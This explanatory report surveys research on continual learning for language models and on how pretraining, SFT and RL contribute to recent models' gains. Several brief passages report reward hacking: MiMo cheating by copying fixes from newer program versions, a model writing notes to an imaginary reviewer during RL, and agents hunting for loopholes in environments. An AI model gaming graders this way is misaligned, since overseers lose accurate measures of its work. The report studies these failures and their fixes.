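All the training described so far happens before release. A model's weights usually stay fixed afterwards, so a model that misreads a company's invoices will keep misreading them unless someone includes a correction in its input. Continual learning would let it improve from experience. The main technical obstacle is that training a model on something new tends to degrade what it learned earlier.

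### Four ways to learn from use

A model can learn within its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. If a user explains that invoices over $5,000 need two signatures, the model can apply the rule until the session ends but does not retain it afterward.

Software can also save the rule as a note and add it to later sessions. ChatGPT's memory feature works roughly like this. *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, an essay in the AI training newsletter Interconnects, argues that such notes can bring models much closer to continual learning, because a model can look up a user's past corrections. Dwarkesh Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by giving each beginner the previous beginner's written notes.

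A third option is for a developer to collect many users' sessions, train a new version on them, test it and release it to everyone. According to Interconnects, releases are likely to become more frequent anyway, because a developer can take a checkpoint from the middle of a long RL run, add preference and safety training, and release it. Users may feel that the model is learning continually, even if it learned nothing from their sessions.

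Finally, the weights can change during use, either temporarily while the model reads one document or permanently.

### What context costs

Patel compares the storage needed for context and for weights, using Meta's Llama 3 70B. Each token in context adds about 320 KB to the model's cache, which holds the results of earlier calculations so that the model doesn't have to repeat them. In pretraining, 15 trillion tokens shaped 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each, which gives

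(70 × 10⁹ × 16) / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.075 bits per token.

Since 320 KB is about 2.6 million bits, context takes up roughly 35 million times as much storage per token.

At that rate, a million tokens of context would need 320 GB, more than twice the 140 GB the weights occupy. An assistant that read 100,000 tokens every working day would accumulate about 12.5 million tokens in six months, or 4 TB of cache for one user.

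These figures measure storage rather than knowledge. Pretraining text is highly repetitive, and developers can compress the cache. Saved as plain text, the same six months would take only about 50 MB, and software could search it for the relevant parts. So the arithmetic gives a good reason not to keep everything in context, but a weaker reason to change the weights.

### Patel's argument and the reply to it

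Patel argues that some of the most valuable information appears only in deployment, because a developer can't know in advance how a particular company works or which mistakes the model will make there. He says RL environments can't supply this information, because many jobs are impossible to copy and repeat. He also says context can't hold it for long, whereas compressing experience into the weights would preserve it and help the model generalise, as he thinks it does in people. If he is right, a model has to update its weights to become really good at such jobs. He adds that 30% to 50% of a developer's compute goes to serving users and currently does nothing to improve the model.

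The argument also depends on a method that can learn from one user's experience. Patel acknowledges that updating weights usually takes far more examples than learning in context. He is hopeful about self-distillation and, more speculatively, about rehearsal in simulations. He imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work with someone for a week, get a thumbs up, and then transfer what it had learned into its weights.

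Those who hold the opposing view agree that deployment matters but think a model can learn there without changing its weights. They argue that training can be inefficient because it happens once and billions of sessions use the result. If training in enough RL environments makes a model very good at learning within a session, and six months of work fit into its context window, the model could learn a job much as a new employee does.

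Patel replies that all this learning would be lost when the session ended. He also doubts that RL generalises so well, citing a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when it is used with long ones. Patel admits he may be reading too much into this remark, which could equally mean that developers should train on longer contexts. The third premise is the most doubtful, because saved notes also outlast a session. The case for weight updates depends on whether they teach a model something that good notes would not, without damaging it too much.

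### How researchers measure the damage

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. Researchers measure it by testing the model before and after training on benchmarks unrelated to the new task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) used six such benchmarks, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

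A fair comparison of how much two methods make a model forget requires equal success on the new task, because a model that learns nothing also forgets nothing. The three researchers therefore trained dozens of models by each method with different settings, and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method achieved. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, one at a time. With RL, the model's scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as it improved on the new task, while with SFT those scores fell substantially. In mathematics, even a small gain with SFT came with a sharp drop in the old scores.

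### Why RL forgets less than SFT

The explanation in *RL's Razor* is that RL changes the model's behaviour less. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the new task,

KL = Σ π₀(y) ln(π₀(y)/π(y)),

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of response y before and after training.

Suppose a network has to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even digit counts as a correct answer for an even image. For one such image it answers "4" half the time, "8" 30% of the time and "7" 20% of the time. RL penalises only the 7, so the probabilities might become 62%, 37% and 1%. SFT on examples that always answer "8" might give 1%, 98% and 1%. Both versions are right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence from the original probabilities is 0.43 for RL and 2.20 for SFT.

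In an experiment with digits like these, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. RL has no protection against forgetting beyond keeping this divergence small. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal designed SFT labels for the digit task to minimise the divergence, SFT forgot even less than RL did. Learning only from the model's own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, worked about as well as GRPO. The important factor is apparently training on-policy, meaning on responses the model has just written.

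Patel argues that RL disrupts a model little because its updates are sparse, leaving most of the weights unchanged. *RL's Razor* contradicts this, reporting that the sparsity came from low-precision arithmetic, which rounded small changes away. At higher precision the sparsity disappeared, and performance was the same.

RL can still weaken a model's other skills. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training Qwen on mathematics made it worse at using tools. Nobody has tested the KL relationship at frontier scale, and the three researchers don't know why a larger divergence on one task should harm performance on others.

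### Self-distillation from an expert's answers

RL needs a grader, and most real work doesn't come with one. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) replaces the grader with the model's own ability to learn from an example in its context. As in the rubric-guided self-distillation described earlier, the student writes a response, a teacher copy with extra context calculates probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Here the extra context is an expert's answer instead of a rubric, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's instead of staying frozen.

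If x is the task, c the expert's answer and y the student's response, the quantity to reduce is

Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁)).

The first distribution is the student's and the second is the teacher's. The team found that swapping the two worked better in practice.

The teacher is a good target because it is competent and close to the original model. On a tool-use test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of tasks alone and 100% when it could see the expert's answer. The perfect score is unsurprising, but the model's reasoning was also valid in all 50 responses that the team read. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT.

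The team also tried to teach the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles:

| Method | All details correct | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

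An indirect question might be which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025. Self-distillation clearly taught the facts better than SFT did, but giving the model the right article worked slightly better than self-distillation, without changing any weights. A real search system would sometimes fetch the wrong article, so self-distillation and search are probably closer in practice than they are in the table.

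The method looks more useful for skills, which are harder to look up. One model learned to answer science questions, use tools and reason about medicine in turn, and it kept its earlier gains. A model trained with SFT lost much of each skill once it moved on to the next. The gains from self-distillation over the original model also persisted at 128 attempts per problem, so the training did more than raise the frequency of answers the original model could already produce.

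Self-distillation works better with larger models, because a weak model is a poor teacher. On the science questions, it scored below SFT at 3 billion parameters, but four points above it at 7 billion and seven points above it at 14 billion. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. The student also learned unwanted habits, such as starting with "Based on the text" when it had no text. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues still saw some forgetting. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the method treats the teacher as the complete solution at every token, which favours learning over retention.

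Patel wants to use a week of ordinary work as the teacher's context. This is much harder than using the expert answers to well-defined tasks in these experiments, and the team leaves noisy examples and user conversations to future research. The teacher's guidance also becomes less useful once the student has made a serious mistake, because the rest of the response builds on that mistake. Patel suggests having the teacher rewrite the response from the mistake onward.

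### Changing only a few weights

Another approach is to store new knowledge where it will interfere least. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a model with a memory of a million slots, of which each token reads only a few dozen to a hundred or so. During training, they updated just the slots that a new fact used heavily and ordinary text used rarely. Each slot's score was

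(share of this batch's reads) × ln((B + 1)/(b + 1)),

where B is the number of batches of ordinary text and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. Suppose two slots each account for 1% of the reads, and B is 1,000. A slot that all 1,000 batches used scores zero, so training leaves it alone. A slot that nine of them used scores 0.046 and may be updated.

In one experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters learned 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on a separate set of factual questions fell by 89% when all its weights were updated, by 71% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and by 11% with sparse memory. With sparse memory, the model learned the new facts at least as well as it did with the other two methods.

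That is a very large difference, but the model was small and the task was recalling facts, which a search tool can already do. Lin and colleagues are more interested in skills such as coding, which they haven't tested. The method also needs a model with memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models and again reports rapid learning with little forgetting.

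### A model that writes its own lessons

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) have a model write its own training data. Their system, SEAL, reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. A copy of the model trains on the self-edit and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. SEAL tries several self-edits for each passage and learns to write more like the one that led to the best answers.

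A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 32.7% of questions about a passage correctly before training on it and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. It scored 39.7% when the training text also included implications written by the untrained model, and 47.0% when it included SEAL's implications instead. Implications from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%. When the model had to absorb 200 passages at once, SEAL's lead over the untrained model's implications shrank from 7.3 points to 2.8. Most of the remaining gain came from having any implications to train on, which fits the earlier experiments with rewritten text.

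SEAL did not solve forgetting, and the model's scores on earlier passages gradually declined as it absorbed new ones. Learning to write self-edits is also slow, because testing each one takes 30 to 45 seconds. The training requires questions with known answers about every passage, which ordinary use doesn't provide. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, whereas SEAL chooses only the training data and settings.

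### Weights that change at different speeds

In an ordinary language model, the context changes with every token, but the weights never change after training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a middle ground in which some blocks of weights update often and others rarely. If a fast block overwrites an old fact, a slow block may still hold it and can help restore it. The paper reports promising results on continual learning and long texts with a model called Hope. The idea is sensible, but the slow blocks must also change for a lesson to become permanent, so this design should delay forgetting more than prevent it.

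Test-time training uses weight updates as a temporary memory. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), a model predicts each token as it reads and adjusts some of its weights about every 1,000 tokens. Only weights in the last quarter of the model's blocks change, and each of those blocks also has a fixed layer to protect older knowledge. Attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier tokens, covers only the latest 8,000. Initial training optimizes the starting weights to work well after such updates. The model returns to those starting weights for each new document.

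With 3 billion parameters, the model predicted text slightly better than one with attention over the whole document, at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and ran 2.7 times as fast at that length. But it found a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. Its attention reached back only 8,000 tokens, about 6% of the text, so it probably found the passkey only when it fell within that range. The updates seem to have captured the gist of the text and almost none of its exact details, so an assistant that relied on them might learn a company's style but forget an invoice number.

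*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) applies the same idea with updates that require less compute. With both methods, the model keeps what it learns only while processing the current text, so they are alternatives to long context more than to permanent learning.

### What companies have released

The clearest commercial example is Cursor, a code editor whose Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. The model learns from which suggestions users accept. Patel says that it handles more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. A programmer who generated 1,000 requests a day would need about 1,100 years to produce as much feedback as Cursor gets in a day.

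This works because the feedback arrives within seconds and means much the same thing for everybody. It shows that a company can keep updating a popular model with feedback from its users, but not that a model can learn one firm's habits from that firm's data alone. When Patel wrote his essay, he had seen no model that learned different things for different users in this way.

### What stands in the way

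The most basic problem is a shortage of data, since a user may state a preference only once. Lin and colleagues had to paraphrase each fact many times to fill a training batch, and they warn that repeated updates on such narrow data can damage a model's general abilities.

Privacy makes it harder to solve this by pooling data. A model trained on many customers' sessions might reveal one customer's secrets to another, and removing a secret from the weights is much harder than deleting a note. Separate weights for each customer would prevent such leaks, but a million copies of a 70-billion-parameter model would take up 140,000 TB. If each customer instead had a small add-on like LoRA's, a thousandth of the model's size, a million add-ons would take up 140 TB. But with either approach, no customer would benefit from what the model learned from others, and this shared learning is a large part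 of what Patel hopes for.

Interconnects also questions whether people should want continual learning. It compares continual learning to TikTok's feed, which adapts to a viewer within minutes, and expresses concern about the effect of a much more capable, company-owned system that learns from private conversations. It favors stored memories or personal models that run on a user's own device.

Feedback can also be wrong or malicious. A user might give a thumbs up to a week's work that contains a hidden error, or a competitor might open thousands of accounts and approve faulty code. Self-distillation needs no ratings, but it copies whatever the teacher took from its context. If an agent relied on a false statement from a web page, the update could carry that mistake into later sessions.

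A model that keeps changing also needs repeated testing. If each daily update removed 0.1% of the model's remaining ability on older tasks, it would lose about 31% of that ability in a year. A test of 500 tasks that the model passes 80% of the time has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so comparing each version with the previous day's would almost never reveal the loss, though comparing it with the original release eventually would.

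A developer would also have to repeat safety tests, since bad habits can develop quickly. Anthropic had to discard three days of RL after its model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. A developer with a separate model for every customer could not test each one as thoroughly as a normal release. It might instead limit how far each model could move from a tested original, perhaps as measured by KL divergence, which it can calculate on the new task without rerunning every old benchmark. That would reduce the risk but also limit how much each model could learn.

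## Which of these sources account for the gains of recent models, and which gains outlast a model?

Developers now combine most of these sources in a single model, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed. For coding and other work with tools, the best-documented gains come from RL in environments and from training on records of other agents' work. Both depend heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

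### Why it is hard to divide the credit

The leading closed developers publish final scores but little about how they reached them. Fuller disclosure would help but wouldn't settle which sources account for the gains, because the stages of training depend on each other.

Suppose a developer trains four versions of a model and tests them on one kind of task. The plain version scores 0. Adding relevant text to the pretraining data raises the score to 5, adding only RL leaves it at 0, and adding both raises it to 60. RL therefore adds 55 points, but only when the text is in the pretraining data. Someone reading a report that listed scores after each stage would attribute 5 points to the text and 55 to RL, even though the score would be 0 without the text.

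Controlled experiments give the best evidence because they compare models that differ in only one respect, but most use small models. The next best evidence is a model's scores after each stage of training. Some developers of open models publish these scores, but they rarely train a second version that skips a stage for comparison. Outsiders' claims about closed models are the weakest evidence because outsiders seldom show how they know.

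### Experiments with a fully known training history

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of their models' training data. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems, each needing two to ten operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of various lengths, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

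On problems as short as those in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, provided that the model trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which it could already solve occasionally. This helps to reconcile the two views of RL described earlier, because RL made the models more reliable on problems that pretraining had covered well and also enabled them to solve problems just beyond those.

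In another experiment, nearly all the pretraining problems shared one setting, such as animals in a zoo. A small share, which needed only two operations each, had a different setting, such as teachers in a school. RL then used both settings equally, with up to 20 operations per problem. When the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the model's skills did not transfer to it during RL. When it made up 1%, RL improved performance there even on the longest problems. The gain depended on both the RL and the 1% of pretraining.

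Zhang and colleagues also studied mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL in which a model keeps predicting the next token, but on narrower, more carefully chosen data. They divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL. By their formula, practising one RL problem took as much compute as mid-training on about 20,000 tokens, because the model made six attempts at each problem.

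The best division of compute between mid-training and RL depended on the difficulty of the test problems. For problems with 11 to 14 operations, using 20% of the compute for RL gave the highest pass@1. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, devoting 80% to RL worked better, and combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8%. A developer who tested only the easier problems would conclude that mid-training mattered more.

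These models were tiny and did only arithmetic, but Zhang and colleagues cite a study of larger models with a similar result. Llama models usually gain less from RL than Qwen models do. After mid-training on structured reasoning data, however, they performed comparably to stronger Qwen models. Some of the apparent gain from RL may therefore come from the data used to train the model just before it.

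### Where Xiaomi's gains came from

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, gives some figures that closed developers keep private. Xiaomi pretrained its Pro model on 30 trillion tokens of text, images, video and sound. Mid-training added records of agents at work, and a short SFT stage followed. During RL, the Pro model's score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and the smaller Flash model's score rose from 48.7 to 65.7.

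RL added 14 points to the new model's score. Before RL, the model was already 39 points ahead of the previous Pro model, MiMo-V2.5, which scored 19.0 after all its training. Xiaomi doesn't say how much of the 39-point lead came from pretraining, mid-training or SFT. The records of agents at work probably account for some of it. If an earlier model produced those records during its own RL, then RL also contributed to that lead.

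ChinaTalk claims that SFT seems to have brought MiMo-V2.6 larger gains than RL did. But Xiaomi reports separate scores for the two stages only for a different and much smaller model. It took Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, used SFT to train it on 77 billion tokens generated by MiMo, and then ran RL separately for each field. The results included these:

| Benchmark | Original Qwen | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
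| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |
| AutomationBench (office software) | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| JobBench (workplace tasks) | 2.6 | 18.3 | 25.2 |
| MiMo Visual Coding, short version (websites) | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.4 |

SFT added more than RL on eight of the 11 benchmarks, and its average gain was 16.2 points, compared with 7.5 for RL. But the SFT examples came from MiMo, which had learned partly through RL, so the small model could learn by imitation some of what the large one had learned through practice. The table shows that distillation worked well for a small model, but it doesn't show which stage contributed more to MiMo-V2.6.

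Whether SFT or RL adds more also depends on the harness. In the table, SFT adds 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and RL adds 5.1. Xiaomi also ran this benchmark in seven harnesses, using a version of the model that had trained in four of them during RL. Averaged across the seven, SFT added 9.2 points and RL added 3.4. The original Qwen model scored 60.6 in its best harness and 36.4 in its worst, where SFT raised its score to 63.9. Much of the larger SFT gain therefore came from learning to work in unfamiliar formats, and less of it from getting better at fixing bugs.

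RL combines several sources of improvement. Coding made up 68% of MiMo's RL tasks, and the graders included unit tests, rubrics and an agent that compared successful attempts. Xiaomi tested this agent in a smaller run of Flash on coding tasks alone. The pass rate was still rising at step 52 with the agent, but without it the model's attempts grew rapidly longer and the pass rate became hard to improve. Some of the gain attributed to RL in a stage-by-stage report may therefore depend on better grading.

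### The case of Mistral Large 4

ChinaTalk contrasts MiMo-V2.6 with Mistral Large 4, a French model whose major gains it attributes to RL, but it gives no scores for the two stages. Gerke reports in *Large 4* that the model scored 59.9% on AutomationBench, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor. Because both scores are for finished models, the increase could come from any stage of training.

Comparing the model's preview with its full release gives better evidence. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported on October 6 that the model was still training and trailed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 on DeepSWE. After about three more weeks of training, it beat both on coding benchmarks, according to Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4*. Late training therefore appears to have made a real difference. But neither outlet says what kind of training it was,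 and the benchmarks may not have been the same.

In 2025, Mistral showed that RL could produce large gains without reasoning traces from other models. It trained Magistral Medium with RL alone and reported a boost of nearly 50% on AIME 2024. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that MAI-Thinking-1, also trained without distillation from other companies' models, improved log-linearly over a long RL run.

RL and distillation may therefore be partial substitutes. If a model learns a skill by imitating a stronger model, RL has less left to add. ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese developers get more out of SFT because they do more distillation. This could explain why SFT looks more important for one model and RL for another, even if both methods would work for either.

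### How much of the compute goes to RL?

Most figures for the share of compute used for RL are estimates by outsiders. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that Qwen used about 5% as much compute for all training after pretraining as for pretraining itself. They thought Google had used less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch, and more for Gemini 3. These estimates are close to the 3.75% reported for the RL of DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

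Xiaomi reports that RL cost $2.6 million for the Pro model and $0.9 million for Flash. Generating rollouts accounted for 43.8% of Pro's RL cost, updating the weights for 43.5%, and grading for 12.7%. Xiaomi doesn't give the cost of pretraining, but a rough estimate is possible. Pro uses 42 billion parameters per token, so pretraining on 30 trillion tokens took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, pretraining cost about $10 million, or about four times as much as RL.

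RL looks far smaller when measured in tokens. The 30 steps that Xiaomi charts used roughly 100 billion tokens, 0.3% of the number in pretraining. Rollouts and grading explain part of the difference, but even the weight updates seem to have used much more compute per token than pretraining did. This is probably partly because the attempts averaged more than 100,000 tokens, and long sequences take more compute per token to process. A quoted share of "compute" is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether it measures tokens, arithmetic or money.

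### Do successive models share a base?

If two models share a base model, better pretraining can't explain why one outperforms the other. Kourabi and Patel claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, and that later training alone produced 18 months of gains. ChinaTalk makes the same claim about Anthropic's Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

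The evidence for these claims is thin, since neither source cites a statement by the companies or a test of the models. Kourabi and Patel follow the industry closely, so their claim deserves some weight, but outsiders can't check it. ChinaTalk treats it as a general rule that models within one generation share a base model. Version numbers can't establish that, because a company can give a newly pretrained model any name it likes.

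Even if OpenAI kept the same base, RL may not account for most of the gains. Kourabi and Patel attribute the newer knowledge of some OpenAI models to mid-training on top of the old base, and they expect that OpenAI uses 5 trillion to 10 trillion tokens for this. That is between a third and two-thirds of Llama 3's pretraining dataset. Training on that much additional text could improve a model a great deal without any RL.

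Some evidence also suggests that pretraining still brings gains. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google benefited significantly from scaling it up, though they give no figures. MiMo-V2.6 led its predecessor by 39 points before RL, a measured gain from 2026, but pretraining may account for only part of it. Anthropic's plan to pretrain a new model in January shows that the company still expects pretraining to be worth the expense. To measure the benefit, a developer would have to give an old base model and a new one the same later training and publish both sets of scores.

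### What a new base model inherits

A developer that pretrains a new model from scratch loses what RL added to the old model's weights, but it can reuse the tasks, graders, text and rollouts behind those gains. Kourabi and Patel describe copies of websites as one-time purchases that developers reuse for later models. They also say that logs from old runs go into mid-training, and Barber and Denain found that developers use successful rollouts as mid-training examples. Old rollouts let a new model start RL with some of its predecessor's skill, so it can attempt harder tasks sooner.

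Xiaomi's experiment with Qwen gives a rough idea of how much a model can learn from such records. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model started from another company's base, so everything it learned from MiMo came through the 77 billion tokens of examples. SFT closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen model and MiMo-V2.6-Pro on AutomationBench, about a quarter on JobBench, and about a sixth on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A new base as large as MiMo would probably learn more from the same records than the small Qwen model did.

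Failed attempts can be useful too. Xiaomi collected early cases in which MiMo cheated, such as downloading a newer version of a program to copy the fix. MiMo rewrote the faulty reasoning and continued the task properly, and Xiaomi added the corrected examples to mid-training. Xiaomi reports that this improved the model's alignment but gives no measurement.

Pretraining data that teaches basic facts and skills stays useful for later models, because each new base model starts with random weights and has to learn them again. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, gains from RL did not carry over to a setting that pretraining had barely covered, which suggests that even very simple examples are worth keeping. An RL task helps only while the model sometimes fails at it or can still do it better.

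### How quickly tasks lose their value

The evidence on how long training tasks stay useful is mostly indirect, such as how quickly models master similar benchmark tasks. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 19.0 on DeepSWE, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 71.9, which is above the pass rate of around 70% at which one of Barber and Denain's interviewees would discard a task. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce security flaws, the score rose from 40.0 to 94.0.

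Xiaomi makes 16 attempts at each task during RL. At a 40% pass rate, almost every group of 16 would contain both successes and failures. At a 94% pass rate, about 37% of groups would contain only successes and be wasted under a pass-or-fail reward. A collection of tasks can therefore lose much of its value within one model generation.

Hard tasks can also become more useful as models improve. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 0 on Xiaomi's own cybersecurity benchmark, so RL on such tasks would have taught it nothing. Its successor scored 80.2 by the end of training, so the tasks must have become useful at some point in between. Developers therefore have a reason to keep sound tasks that their current model always fails.

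Demand for a type of task can change before models have mastered it. A founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments were moving away from simple bug fixes and towards a programmer's whole workplace, including a code editor and project-tracking software. Another interviewee thought that demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and a founder said that skills learned from them don't carry over as well to other work.

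Old environments may also need repairs, because a stronger model can find loopholes that earlier ones missed. Xiaomi had an agent search its coding environments for ways to cheat, fixed what it found, and repeated the process until the agent could find no more. During the final RL run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts, but a later model might find loopholes that the agent did not.

Finer grading can keep an easy task useful for longer. For some coding tasks that MiMo usually passed, Xiaomi multiplied the test result by two rubric scores, one for the quality of the code and one for how the agent had worked. If one successful attempt scores 0.9 on both rubrics and another scores 0.6 and 0.5, their rewards are 0.81 and 0.30 instead of both being 1. GRPO can use this difference to train the model, although the judge's mistakes now affect the reward. Xiaomi wrote the rubrics before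 training and used them throughout, and a developer could use them again for its next model.

Systems that generate tasks may stay useful longer than the tasks they produce. Xiaomi has agents find working features in existing code and turn them into new tasks, even without a bug report or record of changes. Other agents make tasks longer by adding requirements and linking more parts of the program. A developer can run such a system again when the old tasks become too easy for its models, as long as the agents that write and check the new tasks have improved enough to make them harder and fair.
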